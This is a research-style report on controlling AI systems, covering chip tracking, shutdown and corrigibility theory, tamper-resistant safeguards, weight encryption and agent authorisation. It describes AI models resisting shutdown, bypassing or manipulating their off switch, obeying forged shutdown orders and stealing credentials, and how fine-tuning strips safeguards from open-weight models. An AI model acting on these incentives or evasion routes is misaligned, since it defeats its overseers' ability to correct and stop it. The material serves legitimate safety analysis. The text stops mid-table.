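An operator can apparently decline to install the software, or remove it later, and still use the chips. Nvidia has not announced anything that would make a chip stop working without it, and publicly opposes kill switches. Voltgrid News describes the new requirement as a condition of buying from Nvidia, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia has not said when the requirement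 starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses.

A cloud company that expects to buy more chips has a good reason to comply. A smuggler using a front company may not plan to order again, and could remove the software once the chips arrive. Nvidia might notice that the chips had stopped reporting, but it would have to find them by other means. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips are still where they should be.

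Reports from older chips may also be less reliable. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, writes that Nvidia says the signed reports Fleet Intelligence relies on are available only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 can produce attestation reports for other purposes, but the tool apparently doesn't use them, so Nvidia may have to trust H100 readings that the operator could alter.

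Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could use the internet to rent chips in an approved data centre in Malaysia. On November 16, the US Commerce Department announced a separate rule on this kind of remote access (IANS, 2026, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*), and Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

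Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia told him something different in private. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview.

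The association's statement is good evidence of what the industry wanted Congress to believe, but "potentially infeasible" doesn't mean that engineers tried to build the system and failed. Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass. If it is accurate, Nvidia thought it could build the required safeguards, but that doesn't show that they would catch a smuggler.

Other evidence supports Foster's view that the technology can be built. Reuters reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with him that it was readily available. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that working prototypes exist on the H100. The best evidence is that Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 chips.

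The industry's stronger argument is about reliability: trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. The Fund replies that this is circular, because nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. Fleet Intelligence partly answers the industry's objection, but so far only customers who chose to run it have used it, and they had little reason to falsify its results. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not elaborate to Reuters on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

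Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it in 2025, was to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Only the tracking part has reached the defence bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to pass a licence check before connecting.

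## Can control be built into the model itself?

Shutdown orders, chip licences and location checks act on an AI system from outside. A control built into the model's weights would be copied along with them, even by a thief. Researchers want models that accept shutdown, because an outside off switch is more reliable if the system doesn't work against it. They also want safeguards that stay in place when someone else holds the weights. Work on shutdown has been largely mathematical, and work on lasting safeguards largely experimental.

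### Why a machine might resist shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible system would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair its off switch if the switch broke, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it built would be corrigible too.

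In the standard mathematical model of a rational agent, designers give the agent a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. A machine built this way can usually score more by continuing to run, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown even though nobody designed it to preserve itself.

A machine can be rewarded for shutting down, but Soares and colleagues prove that a reward set too low or too high gives it an incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown. Suppose a machine expects to earn 100 points from ordinary work, or 10 points for shutting down after someone presses a button. It gains 90 points if it can prevent the press. If shutting down earns 200 points instead, the machine gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

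They then examine a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the shutdown reward so that the machine always expects the same score either way:

adjustment = expected score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

In the example with 10 points, the adjustment is 90. The machine now shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Unfortunately, it won't give up anything to keep its off switch working either. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will leave out the shutdown function whenever that saves any effort, because the adjustment makes up for any points it would lose in a shutdown.

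The machine also plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the machine could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the machine values this plan at 10 points. A more capable machine might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

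Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. They also advise against simply adding penalties for deception, since a machine that gains by deceiving people would look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for expecting machines to resist shutdown needs stronger assumptions than its supporters have defended. A machine may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, which should matter to a machine that cares about the consequences.

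Soares and colleagues had already considered machines that try to learn what people want, but worried that the method of learning might be faulty. They imagine a machine that maximises people's inner satisfaction, built by programmers who expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine might discover that drugs are the most effective way to satisfy people, and resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them.

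Current models sometimes resist being stopped. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that seven recent models usually stopped when told to, but none did so every time. Thorstad cautions that such tests have not involved serious harm, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine a different goal. It tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the person decides whether to switch it off.

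Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the machine doesn't. Its choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only if it is good. The incentive to defer, which is 6 here, is the difference in value between deferring and the next best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine's estimates allow for the action being either good or bad.

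The incentive to defer vanishes when the machine is certain of the action's value, because the person's decision then adds no information. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10. If it is certain that the action is worth −20, switching off and deferring are both worth 0.

It can also reverse if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

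0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.6 and is still the best choice. If the person is wrong more than about 43% of the time, deferring is worth less than nothing, and the machine does better to switch itself off. That is fairly harmless. The dangerous reversal happens when the machine is more confident that the action is good, because its best alternative is then to bypass the person:

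| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 99% confidence, the machine would bypass a person who makes the wrong decision one time in 40. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the same reversal occurs.

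A machine would sometimes be right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is confident and wrong would bypass the person for the same reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only partly rational, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

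Designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The best-known objection, the problem of fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A machine that learns from people will eventually have learned all it can from them, and then it has no further reason to defer to them. If it started with a mistaken idea of what it was supposed to learn, it will be confident and wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and uncertain only about which colour that is.

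Based on the off-switch game, one could reply that designers should make the machine's uncertainty match what it really doesn't know, including whether its goal is right. This is sound advice, but nobody has shown how to make sure a capable model is uncertain in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game leaves out other ways for the machine to learn what people want. A machine that had another way might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

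### A machine with no preference about when it stops

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training machines to have incomplete preferences. For example, a person may have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris employer offers slightly more money. If the two jobs had been exactly equal in value, the extra money would have made the person prefer Paris.

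Thornley wants a similar gap in a machine's preferences about how long it runs. The machine could prefer one history to another of the same length, so it could still try to do its work well, but it would have no preference between histories of different lengths, however good or bad they were.

Suppose a machine earns $10 a day and its owner may shut it down after one day or two. If the machine does nothing about this, there is a 90% chance that it stops after one day. For $1 it can interfere with the off switch, which reduces that chance to 10%. An ordinary machine that maximises its expected earnings would compare:

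- allowing shutdown: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $20 = $11
- interfering: 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $19 = $18

A machine that only maximizes its earnings would interfere with shutdown if that let it run for two days and earn $19, instead of running for one day and earning $10. Thornley's machine compares only histories of the same length. If it runs for one day, it earns $10 by allowing shutdown and $9 by interfering. If it runs for two, it earns $20 or $19. Interfering costs it a dollar either way, so it doesn't interfere.

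To train this behaviour, developers would give the machine a lower reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on simple game-playing agents and on language models. Two of the language models were then put in new situations where they could pay to influence when they shut down. On average, the probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The training carried over to these situations, but even 23% is well above the zero that the theory predicts for a machine with this behaviour.

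One objection is that gaps in a machine's preferences tend to disappear. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains how this could lead the machine to manipulate its off switch. Suppose that someone would press the button in 50 of 100 possible cases. In the other 50, the machine would keep running, with good results in 25 and poor results in 25. The machine could cause a press in the 25 poor cases, prevent the press in 25 of the original 50, and steer those 25 towards good results. There would still be 50 presses, so the balance between running and stopping would not change. But the machine would now get good results in all 50 cases where it keeps running, and people would no longer decide when the button gets pressed.

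Thornley replies in the comments that interfering nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power. The machine could use those resources to do better at every possible length, so it already prefers not to interfere. Filling in a gap in its preferences creates a preference where there was none, but doesn't reverse one that already exists. This reply is weakest where a machine could avoid shutdown as a side effect of its ordinary work, without using extra resources. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also rejects a related claim, that agents with such gaps must follow plans that are worse by their own standards.

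Thorstad instead argues that the proposal makes machines less useful. In the games Cullen and colleagues used, an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game every time, while an agent with no preference about length chooses each game half the time and averages about 50 coins. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable.

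Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness isn't the same as the number of coins collected, since it compares an agent only with the best it could do in a game of the same length. In response to the broader worry, Thornley argues that outside such games, a machine can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. It can still make long-term investments, as a person might if they were sure that nothing they did could affect when they died. But like that person, the machine might also take foolish risks, because it would ignore the danger of being shut down for bad behaviour.

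### The machine defers to whoever holds the switch

None of these three approaches distinguishes a legitimate owner from a thief. In the off-switch game, the machine tries to do what is best for the person with the switch. Suppose a criminal holds the switch, and the machine can commit a fraud worth +10 to the criminal and −20 to the victim. The machine proposes the fraud, the criminal allows it, and the machine has deferred as its designers intended. A machine with Thornley's preferences would shut down for the criminal as readily as for its developer.

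A model could try to check who is giving the order. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model's instructions identified a trusted operator by the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. The model could ask for the signature on a shutdown request to be checked before deciding whether to obey. Without this check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily were also the easiest to stop with forged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stopped for 26 of 32 forgeries.

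The signature check protects an honest operator from outsiders who want to stop its agents, but not anyone from the operator, who writes the instructions that specify which key to trust. A thief could substitute their own key. The developer might train the model to recognise only one key, but anyone with the weights can retrain it, so a control inside the model can constrain them only if it survives retraining.

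### How long does a closed model stay ahead?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in the same position as a thief with a stolen copy. This matters more because open-weight models are close in capability to the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months.

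The size of the gap depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate could be more realistic.

With a gap of four months, a company that released a closed model in August and blocked a dangerous use could expect a model of similar ability to be available for download in December. People could run that model without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. Some of these abilities are already serious. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000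 per attack.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. The model may still contain the knowledge it refuses to share. Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the weights and can undo the refusal using much less computing power than training a new model.

Several research groups have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. In one method, bi-level adversarial training, a simulated attacker retrains the model to comply with harmful requests (the inner level), and the developer adjusts the original weights so that this retraining achieves less (the outer level). These steps repeat until the simulated attacks make little progress. The developer also has to check that the model remains good at ordinary tasks and that honest users can still adapt it. Other researchers alter the weights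 so that retraining takes longer and costs an attacker more, though an attack remains possible.

The results so far are discouraging. Researchers have repeatedly removed safeguards from open-weight models, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that even defences built to withstand retraining are easy to defeat.

A defence can look stronger than it is because of how its developers tested it. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests models under many kinds of tampering, points out that developers often evaluate only the original model. Those evaluations reveal little about how the model will behave after someone changes its weights. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards, so a hospital that adapted an open-weight model to its own paperwork might damage them by accident.

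Developers of open-weight models also have to get the defence right before release, because they can't recall downloaded copies. An attacker can make any number of attempts in private and needs only one to succeed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A safeguard may withstand retraining for longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this by filtering material on a dangerous subject out of the data used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then find suitable material and train the model on it, which should be harder than getting it to reveal something it already knows.

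The researchers used questions as an indirect test of their models' knowledge about biological threats. The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. They resisted all but one of the attacks better than any other model tested. Their scores on those questions also didn't change after harmless retraining on Wikipedia text, so an honest user would be less likely to bring the knowledge back by accident.

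This is the most encouraging published result for open-weight models, and the retraining was more extensive than in the earlier studies that the researchers compared. But 300 million tokens is still a small amount by the standards of AI training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 7 billion weights, that comes to

6 × 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

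or about three and a half hours on one chip running at a full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Real training is less efficient and would take longer, but a well-funded group could afford far more than this. The result is better evidence that filtering would stop a casual user than that it would stop a state.

Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out specialist documents about pathogens and still have a useful general model. Leaving out the knowledge needed to attack computers is much harder, because programmers need most of the same knowledge to write and repair software. A model that was not trained on a dangerous document may still be able to use it if someone supplies a copy.

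The developer has to choose filtering before the most expensive part of training begins, so it can't fix a model that is already in circulation. It also does nothing about developers who don't filter. But once filtering is done, the protection doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation or on a key that could be stolen.

### Weights that only approved hardware can read

The methods above assume that an attacker can read and change the weights. Encryption could prevent this by tying the weights to particular hardware. It relies on remote attestation, the signed report in which a chip identifies itself and the software it is running:

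1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a secure server.
2. The operator copies the encrypted file to a machine with a protected processor, which sends the server an attestation report.
3. The server checks that the processor and its software are on the approved list. If they are, it sends the key in a form that only that processor can read.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model. Users see the model's answers but never the weights.

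A thief who copies only the encrypted file can't use it. A foreign buyer with approved machines can run the model, but can't retrain it unless the approved software allows retraining. If it doesn't, the operator can't change the weights, so the model's safeguards don't have to withstand retraining. If the processor doesn't store the decryption key, the developer can also refuse to resend it when the machine next restarts.

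Decrypting the weights takes little computation. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations per byte, decrypting it takes about 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which an H100 at full capacity could do in roughly five milliseconds. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder, and depends on the protected execution that Ansari rated as still needing research.

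Encryption also has to cover every copy of a model. Developers normally leave the weights unencrypted during training, so a thief who breaks into their network may be able to steal a readable copy. Dalrymple's version of FlexHEG would close this gap by keeping large models encrypted throughout training. Even then, a user could collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. The imitation might be less capable, but it wouldn't need the developer's key.

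A developer could let anyone download the encrypted file and give keys only to approved machines. People could then run the model on their own premises while the developer kept some control over it. But this would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users would need the developer's permission to inspect or change the weights.

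## Can someone other than the operator limit what an AI agent may do?

An AI agent can do little with model weights and chips alone. It needs access to a bank account to pay a bill, and an account on somebody's platform to send a message. The bank and the platform can refuse the agent whatever its operator wants, as Hugging Face did when it shut out OpenAI's agents in July.

Some banks now have a policy of blocking AI agents. On October 27, 2026, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told customers that it was blocking third-party personal AI agents from online banking (PYMNTS, 2026, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令*), a memo to RBC's staff mentioned Meta's assistant Muse and said the two main reasons for the block were that agents might do things customers didn't expect and that the bank might be legally liable.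 BMO, CIBC and TD are blocking agents too (Lagerquist, 2026, *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents, citing safety and security*). Earlier in October, the head of the American broker Charles Schwab said that his firm was stopping unauthorised agents that tried to move clients' money.

RBC's ban holds even if the customer wants the agent to have access and Meta is willing to provide it. The ban is a simple control that doesn't depend on the operator, but it shuts out useful agents along with harmful ones. Researchers have proposed permission schemes that would let a bank admit particular agents for particular purposes and withdraw permission later.

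### Knowing whose agent it is

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls outside the agent. It compares these controls to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training an agent in good behavior to training drivers.

One proposal is to give an identifier to each agent instance, which is a single running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Thousands of people may use the same model, so a service that blocked the model would shut out all of them because of what one agent did. An identifier would let the service block only that agent. An agent may also create sub-agents and divide a harmful task among them, and identifiers could link the sub-agents' activity to the original agent. An IP address is a poor substitute because it can change and several users may share it.

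An identifier alone doesn't show who is responsible for an agent. Someone must also verify the identity of a person or company and link it to the agent, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. A trusted intermediary could keep the name of the person behind an agent private and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal case, much as a registry holds the name of a car's owner while the number plate is visible to everyone.

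An identifier could also come with certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use or how much it may do without human review. Certificates are only as reliable as the organisations that issue them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

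### Permission from a named person

A service also needs to know what the agent's user has allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would adapt two protocols that are already in wide use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar application reads someone's flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds an identity provider, such as Google, which confirms who the user is. Their version for agents works like this:

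1. The user logs in to the identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains its identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their digital fingerprints, so nobody can transfer the permission to an agent with a different token.
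4. The agent presents the tokens to a service. The service verifies them and checks that the permission covers what the agent is asking to do.

The delegation token should also specify when it expires or where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. Agents can steal credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and a stolen token is less useful if it grants narrow permissions and expires soon.

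South and colleagues recommend writing the limits as formal rules about resources, such as "read-only access to this folder". Ordinary software can enforce a rule like that, so an agent can't open other folders even if someone tricks it. Rules about tasks, such as "draft a financial report", are much harder to enforce, because a task can involve almost any series of actions. Users could describe the limits in plain English, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and check the result, though they might miss any errors in the translation.

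Nobody can write rules for every case, so South and colleagues suggest that an agent should need a person's approval for anything the rules neither allow nor forbid. Chan and colleagues propose an oversight layer that detects when an agent's action needs review and lets the user, a manager or a trusted automated system reject it. But people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading them.

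### A bank transfer, step by step

Suppose Maria uses an agent that a software company runs for her, and asks it to pay her plumber $400. Her bank accepts agents with delegation tokens, and her email company is the identity provider. Maria has signed a token that lets the agent pay up to $500 at a time and $1,000 a day from one account until the end of Friday. She must approve any new payee.

When the agent requests the transfer, the bank checks that:

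- the tokens are genuine and belong to Maria and this agent;
- the permission hasn't expired, and Maria hasn't revoked it;
- the payment is within both limits;
- Maria has approved the plumber as a payee.

The agent never needs Maria's password. The bank enforces the limits, so it doesn't matter whether the agent has understood them.

The daily limit can fail if the agent makes several requests at once. If it submits three $400 payments at the same moment, and the bank checks each one against a total of zero spent that day, all three pass even though they add up to $1,200. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the money against the limits before issuing a credential that works for only one payment. The first two payments would reserve $800, and the third would fail.

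The same protocol requires an up-to-date check of the agent's authority for each request. Suppose Maria revokes the permission on Wednesday morning. If the bank checks for revocation before every payment, the agent's next request fails. If the bank checks only the expiry date, the agent can keep paying approved payees, up to $3,000 in total, until the end of Friday. Revocation doesn't bring back money the agent has already sent. Banks can already reverse fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues suggest extending such reversals to agents' mistakes, but they warn that users might then supervise their agents less carefully.

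The software company is the operator here. The table shows which steps depend on it.

| Step | Who controls it | Does it rely on the software company? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the permission | Maria | No, provided that she keeps her own signing key |
| Describing the agent | Software company | Yes |
| Confirming that the permission is still valid | Identity provider | Only if the company is also the provider |
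| Approving a new payee | Maria | No, if the bank asks her directly |
| Making the payment | Bank | No |

If the company keeps the agent running after Maria has revoked its permission, the bank will still refuse to pay. But the company could run a different model under the same identifier, and the bank might not notice. Chan and colleagues list as an open question how a service can verify that a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. South and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could act as identity providers, in which case the bank would be asking the operator whether the operator's agent still had permission.

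Delegation lets Maria control the agent but doesn't restrict Maria herself. If she were a fraudster running the agent on her own computer, she could sign a very broad permission and never revoke it. The bank would have to rely on its own payment limits, its fraud checks and its power to freeze her account, though it could at least tell from the tokens whose agent it was.

### Standards and products in 2026

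Official standards are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps at a conference in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

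Payment companies have moved faster. *Provable Authority* describes three of their protocols. In Google's, the user signs a mandate that matches only a transaction with particular contents. Visa's identifies agents to merchants, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. Other researchers have since proposed an addition to Google's protocol that makes each mandate work only once, even when several requests run at the same time.

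In August, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other firms joined a group that aims to standardise authorisation for agents' payments (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). Visa and Mastercard are also developing a "know your agent" framework with the payments company Ant International so that different companies' systems can work together (PYMNTS, 2026, *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*). Otherwise, a service might not recognise identifiers from a competitor's system, and Chan and colleagues point out that a dominant company could benefit from keeping systems incompatible. Hong Kong has begun testing how financial institutions might identify their customers' agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Hong Kong Tests 'Know Your Agent' Controls in Payment Workflows*).

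Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for purchases by AI agents in September and called for common standards. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were already going ahead without them.

This activity is good evidence that companies expect agents to carry credentials, but it does little to show that credentials will stop a harmful agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

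### A budget that other people set

A bank controls only what happens at the bank, but *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes limiting how much computing an agent can use for anything and letting the people affected by the agent decide whether it may run. The model, published in August, separates the slow decision about the agent's computing budget from its fast enforcement on the chip.

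In the slow part, people who benefit from the agent contribute money to keep it running, and people it harms contribute money to stop it. Each side's strength depends on the individual contributions, *c*:

strength = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)<sup>2</sup>

In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters' strength is (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100, and the objector's is 36. The supporters win with only 20 in total because the formula favours many people over a large amount of money.

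The agent may run if its supporters are strong enough and their lead is large enough. It needs a larger lead to start than to continue. Suppose it needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. The agent in the example, with a lead of 64, can start and can continue if its lead later falls to 30, but a new agent with a lead of 30 couldn't start. A larger lead also gives the agent a larger budget, up to a safety ceiling that contributors can't raise. If the agent falls outside its certified safety limits, it can't run at all, however much support it has.

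The authority signs a chip licence that specifies the model, its budget and the licence period. The chip enforces the licence offline and halts when the budget runs out or the period ends.

Suppose a city uses an agent to manage its electricity grid, and residents set the agent's computing budget once a month. If they turn against the agent on the second day, it may keep running for four more weeks. Chandra and colleagues accept that an agent may do some irreversible things before a halt takes effect. They therefore limit the model to agents whose effects are mostly reversible, and prefer a pause for review to an instant kill switch. They consider city services and shared scientific computing good uses. They rule out weapons, general-purpose chatbots, and personal assistants such as Maria's, which have no community to decide about them. A budget would hardly restrict a bank transfer anyway,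 because it takes so little computing.

Nobody appears to have tested the model in an experiment or deployment, and the paper offers only theorems and worked examples. The main theorem assumes that everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else, and enforcement relies on chip licences and rule-enforcing processors that are still mostly designs. Operators would also need a reason to use such chips. Chandra and colleagues expect a regulator to require them or a community to choose them, and propose capping liability for operators who stay within the authorised limits.

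The model also assumes that somebody has verified every contributor as a separate person. If the objector in the example split the same 36 among nine false identities, the opposition's strength would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 324, enough to stop the agent. A capable agent might instead win over real people by persuading them or by behaving well only while they decide. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem.

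### Agents that pass as people

A bank can apply special rules to agents only if it recognises them. An agent that logs in with Maria's password may look just like Maria. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, are unreliable. An agent can also write an ordinary program to deal with a service on its behalf. Requiring identifiers from all software may be impractical, because ordinary programs don't have them.

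Services could encourage agents to identify themselves by offering them a separate channel with a simpler interface and higher request limits. In an emergency, a service could then suspend that channel without locking people out. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that services might have to act soon, because agents would need a special channel less once they could use websites designed for people. The agents that banks are now blocking can apparently use such websites already. A separate channel also does little to attract fraudsters, who have good reason to avoid identification.

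A more robust reply is that many rules don't require the bank to tell agents and people apart. For example, it could ask for confirmation of every payment to a new payee, whether a person or an agent requested it. Confirmation is a small nuisance for a large transfer, but a website couldn't reasonably require it for every comment.

It may also be possible to trace an agent afterwards. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an authority expose the agent to a distinctive text, called a canary, which the company providing the agent then searches for in its records. The agent doesn't need to be registered in advance. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade detection. To counter evasion, the researchers built canaries that depend on meaning and survive paraphrasing. An adversary who filters them out also makes the agent worse at its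 task. But the search needs the provider's cooperation, so it can't trace an agent whose operator runs a stolen or open-weight model without a provider.

### Services that don't check

An agent's permissions limit it only if the services it uses enforce them. South and colleagues acknowledge that when a scheme relies on a third party for enforcement, that party's reliability becomes a critical point of failure. If nine payment services check credentials and a tenth doesn't, a harmful agent can use the tenth.

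The internet's history gives some reason for pessimism about how quickly safeguards will be adopted. Networks direct traffic using a protocol that doesn't verify the routes they announce to each other. In 2008, an internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes.

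Banks have a stronger incentive to limit agents, because they may be liable for what an agent does with a customer's money. RBC and the other Canadian banks started blocking agents without waiting for a common standard. A bank's checks also protect its own customers even if no other bank has them. Permissions are therefore more promising for protecting a particular account than for containing an agent that can choose among many services.

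### What identifiers do to anonymity

Linking agents to people could expose whistleblowers and others who depend on anonymity. An identity provider might be able to see every service that someone's agent uses. If records of an agent's activity leaked, attackers could learn which agents and users were worth targeting.

Chan and South and their colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks. An agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. It could use a different pseudonym with each service, so that services couldn't combine their records. Users could hold signed credentials themselves and show only the necessary parts, without involving a central provider every time. Chan and colleagues also accept that identity binding won't be appropriate for every use of agents.

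The loss of privacy is fairly small for Maria's transfer, because banks already have to know who their customers are. It would be much greater on a discussion forum that has never asked for names. Pseudonyms help there, but if somebody keeps a record of users' real names so that a court can hold them responsible, a court or a thief could also use it to identify a whistleblower.

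## Could a determined owner or state defeat these controls?

A bank can refuse an AI agent because the agent's operator can't tamper with the bank's computers. A lock on an AI chip doesn't have this protection, because the owner has the chip and can take it apart. Most of the proposed locks haven't been built, so nobody has tested them against a serious attacker. The record of similar hardware suggests that a state could probably defeat the locks on a few chips, but that altering thousands of chips one at a time would be much harder. An owner could also avoid the locks by using chips that don't have them.

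### Who the attackers might be

O’Gara and colleagues use three levels of threat that CNAS set out in 2024. At the lowest, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. At the next, they spend a lot but still hope that nobody notices. At the highest, they spend whatever it takes and don't care who finds out. Ansari instead sorts attackers by who they are:

| Attacker | What they could do | What a lock has to achieve |
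|---|---|---|
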